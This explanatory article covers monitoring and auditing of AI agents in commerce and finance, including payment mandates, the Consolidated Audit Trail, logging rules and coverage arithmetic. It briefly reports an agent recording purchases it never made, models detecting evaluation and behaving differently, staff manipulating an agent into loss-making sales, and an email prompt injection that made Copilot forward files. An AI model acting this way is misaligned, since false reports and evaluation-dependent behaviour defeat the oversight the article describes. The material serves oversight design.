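# Real-time monitoring and auditing of AI-led economic systems

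## What is monitored, and what it means to catch a failure early

Real-time monitoring of AI-led economic systems means measuring what software does as it trades, sets prices, grants credit, decides benefits or makes purchases, so that someone can correct or stop it when it goes wrong. Auditing is slower and less frequent, with an examiner checking such a system against stated criteria and reporting to someone other than its operator. No platform monitors or audits a whole economy. Knowledge of the subject comes from partial systems, such as the controls of one exchange, the appeals files of one agency or the logs of one company's AI agents.

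### One order of oat milk

In an invented example, an AI agent manages a café's stock. When the oat milk runs low, the agent picks a wholesaler and buys six cases for $70 while the owner sleeps. *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* (AP2), a specification for purchases by AI agents, roughly shows how many other systems such an order would involve.

Earlier, the owner approved a set of limits on a "trusted surface", a screen that must run on deterministic code without a language model. The signed limits form an open mandate. The agent fills a basket, and the merchant's system returns a signed copy of it. The agent then uses its own key to sign two closed mandates, one for the basket and one for the payment. Both are tied to that exact basket by a cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the contents. A credential provider, which supplies the means of payment, checks the payment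 mandate against the owner's limits. The merchant checks the basket against the same limits, and its payment processor takes the money. Receipts go back to the agent and the credential provider.

All these checks show whether the agent had permission, but not whether six cases was a sensible amount. According to PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI*, an agent that ran a vending machine in the Wall Street Journal's newsroom in late 2025 started with $1,000 and could spend up to $80 per order. Ten foolish orders of $79 would fit within both limits. Bloomberg Law's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) concerns a San Francisco shop whose agent, Luna, chooses the stock and sets the prices. An agent can order too many candles without exceeding a valid mandate. It can also set bad prices. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), staff talked the company's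 own shopkeeping agent into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss.

Different parties also hold different parts of the evidence of a purchase. Under AP2, the merchant can produce the mandate and receipt for the basket, while the credential provider and the processor can produce those for the payment. Only the agent's side has both. The specification does not define how the payment side would get the basket's contents, so a bank looking for surplus candles would have to ask another party what was in the basket.

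### Testing, monitoring and auditing

An automated decision system is software that makes or largely determines decisions about people, money or goods, with or without machine learning. A credit-scoring model qualifies, and so does a fixed rule that reorders milk when stock falls below a certain level. An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools, such as making payments or placing orders, rather than only producing text or scores. This distinction matters more than it used to because agents increasingly use tools for acting directly (editing files, running code, moving money). Such tools rose from 27% to 65% of the tools agents use between November 2024 and February 2026, according to *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026).

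There are three ways of finding out whether such a system works, and each has its own blind spot.

Pre-deployment evaluation tests a system before it enters use. It can expose defects before they harm customers, and it lets a developer compare versions under the same conditions, but it cannot cover conditions that nobody thought to test. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) gives two further reasons for caution. AI systems can give different outputs for the same input, and some models have detected that they were being evaluated, so they may behave differently in use.

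*Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a live trial in which about 25 journalists at Fortune gave a purchasing agent called Vendo the job of buying supplies for a conference. Vendo turned down requests for firearms and a forged letter on hotel notepaper. But when dozens of requests arrived at once, it lost track of several orders, recorded items as bought when they were not, and ordered everything the night before the event. The goods barely arrived in time. Vendo would probably have passed a test that gave it one order at a time.

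Monitoring is repeated or continuous measurement of a system while it is in use. It can show that something has changed, and when. It is harder to tell whether the change is an error, because that requires ground truth, the correct outcome to check a decision against, which often arrives late or never. Monitoring is also only as reliable as the records it uses. A monitor that used only Vendo's notes would have shown the supplies as bought, but comparing the notes with merchants' receipts would have revealed the discrepancy the same day.

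An audit is a bounded examination of a system against stated criteria, reported to someone other than the system's operator, such as a board, a court or a supervisor (a public authority with legal power to inspect firms, such as a central bank or market regulator). An auditor can check whether the operator's records are true, but a monitor built on those records cannot. However, an audit covers only a sample from a set period, and the system may change the week after. Practitioners do not agree on where monitoring stops and auditing starts. One participant in the workshops that Rao and colleagues drew on asked what the difference was, and their paper lists the relationship between the two among its open questions.

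### What practitioners say they need to watch

NIST AI 800-4, a March 2026 report by Rao and colleagues, sorts monitoring into six categories. They wrote it for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The right-hand column below is illustrative and applies each category to the café.

| Category in NIST AI 800-4 | What it measures | For the café's agent |
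|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | Do orders match what the café sells? |
| Operational | Whether the infrastructure gives consistent service | Did the agent miss its nightly run? |
| Human factors | The quality and transparency of dealings with people | Can the owner tell why it bought six cases? |
| Security | Exposure to attack and misuse | Did text on a supplier's web page redirect a payment? |
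| Compliance | Adherence to laws, standards and directives | Did it buy from a wholesaler without a licence? |
| Large-scale impacts | Properties with wide downstream effects | Does it squeeze small suppliers when thousands of cafés use it? |

The categories come from three workshops and a review of 87 papers. The Center held the workshops in April and May 2025, one each for federal staff (33 attendees), outside experts (26) and a wider consortium (157). The report gives a total of over 250 attendees, although those three figures add up to 216. Two reviewers coded excerpts and workshop notes by theme. This is a sound way to learn what practitioners worry about, but it doesn't measure how well any monitor performs. The report describes best practices, validated methods and even common terminology as still nascent, and it lists obstacles including missing ground truth and logs scattered across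 separate systems.

Rao and colleagues cover only an AI system and the components that interact with it directly. They leave out societal indicators, broader economic trends and the spread of AI models, an omission that matters a good deal for economic questions. Even the sixth category concerns properties of a system. They cite earlier researchers' concern that incident reports can miss a harm spread over thousands of people, because it may be invisible in any individual case. The report would give little help to a supervisor who wanted to know whether purchasing agents were together pushing up the price of milk. It is also mainly about generative AI, though Rao and colleagues consider the concepts relevant to other kinds of machine learning.

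### From a record to a halt

Monitoring can prevent harm only if several steps succeed, roughly in this order. Someone must record what the system received, decided and did; the time-ordered record for one task is called a trace. The records must have enough coverage, which is the share of relevant systems, transactions or links between them that a monitor can observe. A detector must then distinguish abnormal activity from ordinary activity. Audits test whether the records and the detector can be trusted. An alarm must reach a person or program with authority to act, and something must then halt the system, or at least the harmful part of its work.

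Monitoring is a chain of six steps (record, cover, detect, audit, escalate and halt), and a weakness in an early step limits all the later ones. Even an excellent detector can't flag transactions that no one logged. An equally common worry is weakness late in the chain, since a perfect trace of a runaway purchasing agent does little good if nobody on duty is authorized to switch it off. Audits don't quite fit the sequence because they run on a slower schedule than the other steps.

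*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by researchers at Google DeepMind, offers the most ambitious design for joining these parts. It considers markets in which AI agents trade with one another faster than people can follow, and proposes three layers of oversight. AI overseers would watch the market in real time, enforce basic rules and flag signs of fraud, manipulation or systemic risk. Automated adjudicators would take the flagged cases and could place temporary holds on accounts or transactions while they gathered data. Human experts would see only the most complex, novel or high-stakes cases. The system would be built on tamper-proof ledgers of all agent actions and audit trails in a standard, readable form. The paper's recommendations describe a slightly simpler version, with one layer of AI overseers, one of human reviewers, and automated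 containment between them.

None of this is a working system. The paper reports no detection rates or reaction times, and it recommends pilot programmes, for instance on a university campus's energy grid, before anyone builds at scale. In a July 2026 opinion piece, Srikumar and Nguyen argue that there is not yet any mature infrastructure for monitoring the volume of agents now in use.

The design also leaves some hard cases unresolved. A tamper-proof ledger would preserve a false entry like Vendo's just as it would a true one, unless something checked the entry before it was recorded. And if the overseers run on the same underlying model as the agents they watch, they may make the same mistakes. Tomašev and colleagues list faulty safeguards among seven possible causes of agent failure, but they do not explain how the layers would work when a safeguard fails.

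### A clock for "early"

Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* defines real-time failure detection as automated monitoring that tracks an agent's behaviour as it unfolds, flags anomalies, and either halts the agent or hands the matter to a person. "Real-time" in this sense describes the monitor. Whether the monitor is early enough depends on the harm, and a simple inequality captures the condition:

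D + R < T

The detection delay D is the time from the start of a failure to the first valid alarm. The reaction time R is the time from that alarm until a correction or halt takes effect. T is the time from the start of the failure until the harm spreads or becomes irreversible, whichever happens first.

Suppose that at 09:00 a fault makes the café's agent repeat the same order every minute. The wholesaler loads its vans at 09:20, after which the café cannot cancel, so T is 20 minutes. A monitor counts orders every five minutes and raises an alarm after two abnormal counts in a row, so D can reach 10 minutes. The manager then needs 15 minutes to read the message, understand it and switch the agent off. The whole process can therefore take 25 minutes, by which time the café can no longer cancel the orders.

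An automatic pause that took one minute would cut the total to 11 minutes. Such a pause is a circuit breaker, a rule that stops or slows activity when a measured limit is crossed. The café could also keep the manager in charge and count orders every minute, for a total of 17 minutes. Alarming on a single abnormal count would cut D to five minutes, but with the manager's 15 the total would be 20, which is still not quite fast enough. It would also raise the false-alarm rate, which is how often a detector signals when nothing is wrong.

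The next example, also invented, is a slow failure. An agency pays benefits to 40,000 people, and a faulty rule underpays 2,000 of them by $30 a month. After nine months the first of them lose their homes. After 36 months the agency deletes the files it would need to work out what it owes. An annual audit reports the error in month 14, and the agency takes another ten months to confirm it and change the rule. By month 24 it has withheld $1.44 million, which it can still repay because it still has the files. It cannot give people back the tenancies they lost from month nine onwards. A single failure can therefore have several deadlines, and a monitor may catch it in time for only some of them.

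A monthly check of 100 randomly chosen files might help this agency. With 5% of cases wrong, the chance that the sample contains at least one of them is about 99.4% (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰). Recognizing the error still depends on the official who reworks the file being able to establish the right answer. Even if the check raises an alarm after one month, the whole process will take 11 months if the agency still needs ten to react. Faster computers would not help, because the institution is the slow part.

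In practice, none of the three quantities is a fixed number. D varies from one failure to the next, so an average that satisfies the inequality is little reassurance if one failure in twenty takes far longer to notice. T is usually a guess until after the failure. Srikumar and Nguyen mention an agent inside Meta that exposed sensitive user and company data for two hours in March 2026 before anyone caught it. Whether two hours was early depends on who copied the data during that time.

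Partnership on AI offers a rougher guide, without specific times. The need for real-time detection grows with the stakes of an action, the difficulty of reversing it, and what the agent is designed to be able to do, such as choose its own tools or keep a memory between sessions. Partnership on AI classes starting a financial transaction, deleting data and sending a message as irreversible. For an action that really is irreversible, T is close to zero and an alarm after the action cannot be early, so the check has to come first, as the merchant's check of a mandate does in AP2. An alarm can still come in time to prevent later payments in a series, which often make up most of the money.

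### Where the fault lies

How much a monitor must see depends on where the failure comes from. Vendo's failure came from a single system, so comparing that system's trace with the merchants' receipts would have been enough to find the problem, and stopping Vendo would have ended it.

Other harms arise from interactions between systems that each do what their owners asked. Suppose two cafés' agents both watch a wholesaler's milk stock and buy early whenever it runs low. Each purchase lowers the stock and prompts the other agent to buy, until the wholesaler runs out and both cafés have far too much milk. Every order carries a valid mandate, and neither agent's trace contains an obvious mistake on its own. Tomašev and colleagues list misalignment that arises from interactions as one cause, and point to the "flash crash" of 2010, a sudden market collapse in which automated trading programs reacted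 to one another. Finding this kind of harm requires linked records from both sides, and it may be unclear which agent to stop.

A common shock is a fault that hits many systems at once because they share a model, supplier or data source. For example, an update to a widely used model might make it read "case of 12" as a single carton, so that forty cafés order twelve times too much on the same morning. This differs from a cascade, where one system's failure makes others fail, because no café's error caused another's. Each owner sees and fixes only their own café's fault. Only someone who could see all forty errors and knew the cafés used the same model would think to call the model's supplier.

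## Recording and linking what automated systems do

Someone could trace the forty cafés' oversized milk orders to one faulty update only if each café's records named the model and version that generated the order. A usable record of an automated decision includes this and several other pieces of information.

| What the record holds | For the café's order | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
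| Who acted, and for whom | The purchasing agent, for the café's owner | Nobody knows whose limits applied |
| Model and version | The release in use that night | A faulty update looks like forty unrelated mistakes |
| Inputs | The stock count and the wholesaler's product page | Bad data and a bad decision look the same |
| Tools called, and their replies | The stock database and the ordering system | A failed call can pass for a successful one |
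| Action | Twelve cases, at a stated price | Nobody can match the decision to its effect |
| Synchronized time | 02:14:07, on a clock that agrees with the wholesaler's | Cause and effect can appear in the wrong order |
| A shared identifier | One number that café, wholesaler and bank all store | Each firm's record stops at its own door |

A firm can produce the first five by itself, but synchronized time and a shared identifier require other firms to cooperate. Firms seldom do that unprompted, and US securities regulators had to force them to.

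### One order in the Consolidated Audit Trail

The Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) is a database of orders and trades in US shares and listed options. After the 2010 flash crash, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) ordered the exchanges to build it. Regulators already had several audit trails, but the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) explains that merging them was slow and prone to error, and that some could not be linked accurately because they had no sufficiently detailed field in common.

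CAT solves this with a method known in its governing plan as a daisy chain. In the simplified, invented example below, a customer asks a broker, Alder, to buy 100 shares. Alder passes the order to a second firm, Birch, which sends it to an exchange.

| Time | Event | Reported by | Identifiers in the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00:00.000 | Customer's order arrives | Alder | A-17 |
| 10:00:00.020 | Order goes to Birch | Alder | A-17, sent as R-5 |
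| 10:00:00.021 | Order arrives from Alder | Birch | R-5, now B-88 |
| 10:00:00.030 | Order goes to the exchange | Birch | B-88, sent as R-9 |
| 10:00:00.031 | Order arrives from Birch | Exchange | R-9, now X-3 |
| 10:00:00.032 | Exchange executes the order | Exchange | X-3 |

Each firm reports the number an order came in under and the number it went out under, without needing to know the whole route. The central database matches reports that share a number, here R-5 or R-9, and then gives all six events a single CAT-Order-ID.

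If Birch reports R-6 by mistake, the chain breaks in two, and a regulator sees an order with no recorded destination after Alder and a separate order at Birch with no recorded origin. If Birch's clock runs five milliseconds slow, Birch seems to have received the order before Alder sent it. Either mistake shows up as a mismatch because sender and receiver both report each handover. Having both report doubles the number of reports, and the SEC has asked whether one per handover would be accurate enough.

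CAT also covers changes to orders and cancellations. It records what happened to an order, but not why a program placed it. To understand an AI agent's decision, someone would still need the inputs and the model version from the firm that ran the agent.

### Late for a crash, early enough for some frauds

Firms must report a day's events by 8:00 the next morning, Eastern Time. FINRA CAT, the company that runs the database, checks the reports and returns errors by noon. Regulators must have the raw data by 8:00 on the second day after the trade. Firms have until 8:00 on the third day to send corrections, and the corrected and linked version is due by 8:00 on the sixth day.

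A regulator who relied on CAT might not see a trade made at 10:00 on Monday until 8:00 on Wednesday, 46 hours later, and even then the trade would not be linked to the rest of its order. The flash crash temporarily erased nearly $1 trillion of market value within minutes, according to CNA's *Wall Street regulator proposes to take control of market surveillance tool*. In terms of D + R < T, the detection delay D alone would be several hundred times the deadline T. Regulators and exchanges have faster sources, such as the feed from a single exchange's order book, but only CAT gives them order-level information across markets.

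Many kinds of misconduct leave more time to respond. One example is front-running, which means trading ahead of a client's large order to profit from the price move it will cause. CNA reports that the SEC used CAT data to pursue an alleged $47 million front-running scheme. If such a scheme runs for months, a week-old record can still help to end it. The record can also show who owes money to whom, which matters even after the trading has stopped.

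A faster CAT is technically conceivable, but policy has moved in the opposite direction. To save money, the SEC relaxed requirements in September 2025, including the deadlines for linking orders. In its 2026 release, the SEC asks how quickly regulators need the data and what would happen if firms reported less often than daily.

### What the trail costs, and what it no longer holds

CAT handles far more records than its designers expected. The 2016 plan allowed for 58 billion records a day, or about 14.6 trillion a year. The actual count was 109 trillion events in 2022, 116 trillion in 2023 and 154 trillion in 2024, more than ten times the plan. One reason is the growth in options quotes. According to SEC staff, the median daily number rose from about 8.8 billion in January 2017 to 243.8 billion in March 2025.

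The SEC had estimated running costs of about $55.8 million a year. The first budget for 2025 was more than $248 million, and successive cuts brought that year's figure down to about $188 million. The 2026 budget is about $156 million, or roughly one dollar per million events at the 2024 event count. Recording and linking each event costs very little, but the total is high because there are so many events.

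Some of the savings came from keeping less data. Under amendments the SEC approved in early 2026, the exchanges may delete all CAT data after three years, and quotes from options market makers (firms that continuously offer to buy and sell) after six months. *A Leaner CAT for 2026*, from the law firm Katten, reports the exchanges' own estimate that this package of changes would save $55 million to $73 million a year. An investigator who first suspects a pattern in market makers' quotes eight months later may find them deleted.

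The SEC has also stopped requiring CAT to collect customers' personal data. In 2020 it exempted the exchanges from collecting the social security numbers, dates of birth and account numbers that the original plan called for. In February 2025 it exempted them from collecting the names, addresses and birth years of US individuals. In January 2026 it made both exemptions permanent, extended them to foreign customers, and let the exchanges remove the customer details they already held.

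Regulators can follow one customer across several brokers in the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT). A broker first converts the customer's social security or taxpayer number into a scrambled value, and a separate, secure system converts that value into a CAT Customer ID. The ID links the customer's trades without revealing the customer's name. To learn the name, a regulator has to ask the broker. This protects millions of people who have done nothing wrong, but it adds a step to each investigation. The extra step is probably tolerable because the record already arrives days late.

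Who should own and pay for the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) has been in dispute for years. In July 2025 a federal appeals court threw out the cost-sharing arrangement, and the SEC approved a replacement that lets the exchanges bill brokers only until March 2028. *SEC Urged To Adopt CAT To Fix Market Surveillance Tool* (Corso, 2026) reports that the exchanges told the SEC there was "no realistic fallback" if CAT went away. Project 2025, a conservative policy manifesto, had called for abolishing CAT.

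Katten's *Letting The CAT In* (2026) describes the SEC's proposal of 20 November 2026 to keep the system and run it directly. Exchanges and brokers would report substantially the same information as now, but to the SEC or a company it appoints. Congress would fund the system instead of the industry, but the SEC recovers its funding through fees on exchanges, so brokers and their customers would probably still pay. Certain clock-synchronization rules would apply to exchanges for the first time. Instead of meeting today's numerical limits on error rates, each firm would have written procedures for correcting errors and review them at least once a year.

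Comments are due by 25 January 2027, according to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026). Markets Media's *SEC Chair Says Fundamental Changes Should Be Made to CAT* reports that the handover would probably not be complete until late 2027. Until then, the 29 exchanges and associations that own CAT remain responsible for it.

### Identifying an agent and tracing its work

CAT took twelve years to go from rule to full operation, even though its industry has licensed members and a single regulator. AI agents act across many industries, often for people without a licence. Srikumar and Nguyen illustrate the difficulty with a bank whose agents check new clients' identities and pull their credit histories. The bank may be willing to pay for complete logs, but several companies hold the data and do not share it.

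The most developed candidate for a common format is OpenTelemetry, an open-source standard for recording what software does. It divides a trace into spans, one for each operation, such as a call to a model or a tool. Each span includes the ID of its trace and, unless it is the first, the ID of the span that caused it. OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI add standard names for details such as the model requested, the tool called and the number of input and output tokens (the chunks of text a model processes).

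When the café's agent calls the wholesaler's system, it can send the trace identifier along with the order. If the wholesaler stores the identifier, the two businesses' records of the purchase can be linked, much as Alder's and Birch's reports are. But the wholesaler can also ignore it and start a new trace. CAT's daisy chain works because the law binds the parties at both ends of every link, which a technical convention cannot do.

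A shared format is still worth having. FINRA CAT accepts reports in a range of formats and has to spend computing power converting them, and the SEC says its staff have seen this cause problems later in the process. Srikumar and Nguyen want a format for agent traces that records at least which model ran, which tools it used and what data it accessed. They also want it to include privacy protections from the start, including rules on who can read a trace and how long it can be kept. Removing personal data from CAT's design took the SEC and the exchanges about six years, which supports the case for including those protections early.

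Identifying an agent can be difficult because "agent" can mean the model version, the running copy, or the person or firm that answers for it. A cryptographic key, like the one a purchasing agent uses to sign its mandates under AP2, only partly identifies the agent. Its signature shows that someone with the key approved the order, but if the café runs five copies of the agent with one key, the signature doesn't show which copy signed or whether the model behind them has changed. A good trace would record all three identities separately. A CAT-style ID would identify the owner well enough for most purposes, because a supervisor could use it to group one owner's agents without learning the owner's name until there was a reason to ask.

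AP2's signed mandates make a purchase almost as traceable as an order in CAT, except for a gap between the merchant's records and those on the payment side.

### What a tamper-evident log can prove

An operator whose agent has caused a loss may be tempted to edit the log. A hash chain makes edits detectable by giving each entry a code calculated from that entry and the previous code. Real systems use codes of about 64 characters, but this example uses two digits. The rule is to multiply the previous code by 7, add the amount of the new order, and keep the last two digits.

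1. The first order is $70. With no previous code, the result is 70.
2. The second order is also $70. 70 × 7 + 70 = 560, so the code is 60.
3. The third order is $45. 60 × 7 + 45 = 465, so the code is 65.

The café sends that last code, 65, to its accountant. Later someone changes the first order to $40 to hide an overspend. Recalculating the chain now gives 40, then 50, then 95. The last code no longer matches the accountant's 65, so something in the history has changed.

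A two-digit code is easy to cheat, because changing the first order to $170 would also give 70 and leave the rest of the chain the same. Real hash functions make it practically impossible to find a second entry with the same code. The accountant is still needed, because an operator who holds the only copy of the chain can edit an entry and recalculate every code after it, and the new chain will be consistent.

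The chain also doesn't prove that an entry was true when written, so Vendo's false purchase records would have passed every check. Nor can it reveal an order that was never logged. The remedy for both problems is a second record from someone else, such as the merchant's receipt.

More elaborate designs record more of each decision. *GaleStorm*, by Young, Teske and Thornton, proposes a receipt for automated checks of medical bills and digital-asset transactions. For each AI model involved, the receipt would hold the model's identity and version, hashes of the input and output, a confidence score, reasons, and a statement from secure hardware about what software ran. A joint hash would link the receipt's public and private parts, so that an outsider could confirm that the private evidence existed without reading it.

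This could answer the real concern that detailed logs expose patients and customers. But GaleStorm is a design, and some of its authors work at a company, Wave 3. They report that checking a receipt takes 0.003 to 0.007 milliseconds, but the broader evaluation, including attempts to break the system, is still to come. They also say that neither an AI agent nor a human operator could depart from the agreed policy without leaving detectable evidence. That may be true of how the policy is executed, but it does not extend to the facts fed into it. If a clinic bills for an operation that never took place, the receipt will contain a correct hash of the false claim.

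### Logging duties under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act will require some operators to keep logs whether or not they find them useful. Three of its articles divide the logging duties for high-risk systems, which include software for assessing people's creditworthiness or eligibility for public benefits.

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be designed to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, including events that help to identify risks and monitor the system in use. Article 19 requires the provider, usually the developer, to keep the logs under its control. Article 26 puts the same duty on the deployer, the organization that uses the system, and also requires it to monitor the system's operation. Both must keep the logs for a period suited to the system's purpose and for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Banks keep their logs as part of the records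 that financial law already requires.

These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that the Omnibus, a package of amendments, postponed the high-risk duties. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses the Act lists by name, including credit and benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law.

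The six-month minimum for keeping logs is short for failures that emerge slowly. In the hypothetical benefits agency described earlier, the annual audit reported the error in month 14. If the agency had kept logs for only six months, it would already have deleted everything from before month eight, including the decisions that led to the first evictions. The Act's detailed list of what a log must contain applies only to remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places, so a lender has considerable freedom over what to record. An agent that only orders milk is not on the high-risk list.

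### The price of keeping everything

Suppose an AI agent takes 40 steps to finish a task and each step produces 8 kB of log. One task then produces 320 kB, and a million tasks a day produce 320 GB, or about 59 TB over six months. Storing those six months of logs would cost around $1,200 a month at an assumed price of two cents per gigabyte per month, a small expense for a company that runs a million tasks a day.

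The total depends heavily on what the log stores for each step. Many agents send the model the whole history of the task at every step. If the log stores that full input each time, step 1 takes 8 kB, step 2 takes 16 kB and step 40 takes 320 kB. A 40-step task then needs 6.56 MB, and the daily total rises to 6.56 TB, about twenty times as much. Storing each new piece once and referring back to it avoids most of the extra storage.

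Srikumar and Nguyen argue that the cost of retaining and processing complete logs becomes impractical. On these figures, processing is the larger problem. At about four bytes per token, 320 GB is 80 billion tokens. A second AI model that read everything at an assumed ten cents per million tokens would cost $8,000 a day, about 200 times the storage bill. Anthropic had a similar problem with classifiers that screen its models' outputs, which initially added 23% to computing costs. The company cut this overhead to about 1% by running a lightweight check on all traffic and a more intensive analysis only on what that check flagged. However, a problem that the lightweight check misses never reaches the more intensive analysis.

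### Sampling, tiering and the failures they miss

Network engineers have long dealt with similar volumes by sampling, for instance by logging one packet of data in every thousand. With agents, it is better to sample whole tasks, because single steps from different tasks would rarely show what caused what.

Keeping the full trace of one task in a thousand works well for common faults. If 5% of a million daily tasks go wrong, the sample will contain about 50 of them on the first day. If a fault affects one task in 100,000, there are ten cases a day, and the sample has about a 1% chance of including any of them that day. On average, it would take 100 days to record the first example, by which time about 1,000 tasks would have gone wrong. If the fault is a single catastrophic payment, there is a 99.9% chance that its full trace will not be kept.

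Sampling also breaks links between firms' records. If the café and the wholesaler each keep one task in a thousand at random, both will keep a record of only one purchase in a million. They can avoid this by using the shared identifier to choose which tasks to keep, for example every task whose number ends in 000.

The alternative is to record more where more is at stake. Operators can decide how much to log using the three factors that Partnership on AI uses for real-time detection: stakes, reversibility and what an agent's design lets it do. Its examples of high stakes include access to sensitive personal or financial data, messages that could create legal liability, and the power to change critical code. Scheduling and summarizing are low-stakes tasks, and actions in a test environment are reversible.

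A firm could combine the two approaches. Suppose 2% of its million daily tasks involve a payment. It could keep a 1 kB summary of every task (1 GB), full traces of all 20,000 payment tasks (6.4 GB), and full traces of one in a thousand of the rest (0.3 GB). The total is 7.7 GB a day, or 2.4% of the complete log.

The danger is rare failures by agents that looked harmless when someone assigned the tiers. Srikumar and Nguyen describe a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, that let an attacker send an email instructing the AI to pass on a user's sensitive files, without the user having to click on anything. An assistant that can open confidential files is not low-stakes, even if it mostly summarizes email, so an agent's tier should depend on the most dangerous thing it can access rather than its usual task.

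Even carefully chosen tiers will sometimes be wrong. One safeguard is to keep complete traces of everything for a week, about 2.2 TB in the example above, and thin them out afterwards. Investigators would then have the full record of any fault noticed within seven days of occurring. After that, they would have only a summary, unless the fault happened to fall in the sample. For a high-risk system in the EU, thinning the traces that early would conflict with the six-month minimum.

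## Coverage: which activity is seen, and by whom

A firm can keep perfect traces of its AI agents while nobody outside the firm knows the agents exist. How much an outsider can see depends on coverage, which can differ widely between systems, transactions and links.

Suppose a city asks its 100 cafés to register their purchasing agents, and 80 do. The city now covers 80% of the systems. But if the other 20 cafés belong to a chain that places 60% of all orders, the city covers only 40% of the transactions. The register may show none of the links, such as which wholesaler each agent buys from or whose model it runs on.

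### The arithmetic of links

Suppose 80% of firms report, each independently of the others. If a monitor needs reports from both sides to reconstruct a deal, it sees 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the links between two firms. A chain through five firms requires five reports, so the monitor sees only 0.8⁵, or about 33%, of those chains. To see 80% of them, it would need about 96% of firms to report.

Coverage is much better if one report per link is enough, because a link then disappears only when both neighbours are silent.

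| Firms in the chain | Visible if every firm must report | Visible if one report per link is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 64% | 96% |
| 3 | 51% | 93% |
| 5 | 33% | 87% |
| 10 | 11% | 73% |

The right-hand column depends on each firm naming its trading partner in a way others can match. It also lacks the cross-check that the Consolidated Audit Trail gets from having both sides report.

The assumption of independence is also doubtful. For example, ten firms might deal in five fixed pairs, with two of the firms silent. If the monitor needs reports from both firms in a pair to see their link, it sees four of the five links when the silent firms deal with each other, but only three when they deal with firms that report. Real firms are usually silent for a reason, such as being small, foreign or exempt. A firm with something to hide can also choose partners who won't expose it.

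### Government lists of algorithms

Several governments publish lists of their own automated systems, and auditors have compared some of these lists with what agencies really use.

The Netherlands opened a public algorithm register in December 2022. In 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit asked 70 central government organizations what AI they were using or trying out, and they named 433 systems. Only about 5% of those were in the register.

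Since February 2024, UK central departments have had to publish records of algorithmic tools that deal directly with the public or significantly influence decisions. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee counted 33 records in January 2025. In a National Audit Office survey in autumn 2023, 32 of 87 government bodies had already deployed AI. The two counts measure different things, since the duty covers only some tools, but 33 records still looks low.

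US federal agencies listed more than 1,700 AI uses when they first published their 2024 inventory, which leaves out the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. In 2023 the Government Accountability Office reviewed 20 agencies' earlier inventories and found incomplete or inaccurate data in 15 of them.

The US list is probably the longest partly because a law requires agencies to compile it every year. The Dutch register was voluntary when the auditors checked it. The British requirement was government policy, with no penalty for departments that ignored it.

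None of these lists can show how many systems are missing from it. Comparing it with a second list can give an estimate, by a method biologists use to count fish. Suppose a register lists 60 systems, an auditor's separate search finds 100, and 30 appear on both. The register includes 30% of the auditor's systems, so if it also includes 30% of all systems, the total is 60 ÷ 0.3 = 200. This estimate will be too low if both lists tend to include the same conspicuous systems, which seems likely. Even a complete list of systems would not show how much each one does, since one entry might be a chatbot with ten users and the next a system that decides benefits for 40,000 people.

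### What financial authorities know about firms' AI

Financial supervisors can require answers from the firms they oversee, but their view of AI is also incomplete. The fullest account is the Financial Stability Board's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025). The Board, which coordinates national financial authorities, surveyed its members in early 2025 and received 28 responses, from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and one international organization. It also drew on interviews, public data and meetings with firms and academics.

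A large majority of respondents collected data on AI adoption, mostly through surveys of firms. Fewer than half did so every year, and none did so more often. Many of the surveys were voluntary, and authorities used different definitions of AI. Firms also classified models inconsistently. Some banks that bought a model and then modified it called it a third-party model, while others called it their own.

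An annual survey may be frequent enough to detect banks slowly becoming dependent on one supplier, but its detection delay D would be far too long for a fault that spreads in a day.

The Board divides its suggested measurements into direct indicators and proxies. Direct indicators include inventories of AI uses that record what each use is for and how much depends on it. Proxies include patents, job advertisements and technology spending, which are cheaper to collect but can mislead. Among the largest US banks, AI's share of patent applications levelled off over the three years before the study, but a fortnightly US Census Bureau survey showed a sharp rise in lenders' use of AI in 2025. The two sources cover different sets of firms, but a supervisor who followed only patents might have thought adoption had stalled.

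Supervisors don't yet have direct indicators of links between firms' models. The Board says that no measure is available of how AI models interact in markets, and that few authorities collect data on whether AI makes firms trade alike. It suggests counting the firms that use each popular model, or looking for statistical associations between AI use and price swings. It also cites working-paper evidence that trading volume, volatility and bid-ask spreads changed when ChatGPT was down. Studying outages this way can reveal a hidden dependence on a model, but a supervisor can only do it after an outage has happened.

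The Board's case study is about dependence on a few suppliers of generative AI. It describes a supply chain with five layers: chips, cloud computing, training data, pre-trained models and the applications that people use. Suppose one bank buys a fraud checker and another buys a chatbot from a different company, but both products run on the same model in the same cloud. The banks' supplier lists would share no names, so a supervisor could find the shared dependence only by asking who supplies the suppliers. The surveys generally don't include AI suppliers.

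The best public figures come from the Bank of England and the UK's Financial Conduct Authority. Outside companies implemented 33% of AI uses in UK financial services in 2024, up from 17% in 2022. The top three model providers accounted for 44% of all those named, up from 18%, and the top three cloud providers for about three quarters of cloud use. Firms rated only about 16% of third-party uses as highly material, but each firm rated a service's importance only to itself. A service that is minor to each of 100 banks could still matter if all 100 lost it at once. The Board found little evidence that authorities were studying in depth how easily firms could switch suppliers.

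### Counting tools instead of transactions

Another approach bypasses the firms and counts the tools their agents could use. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) does this for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to other software. An MCP server is a small program that offers one or more tools, such as one for reading a calendar and another for adding appointments.

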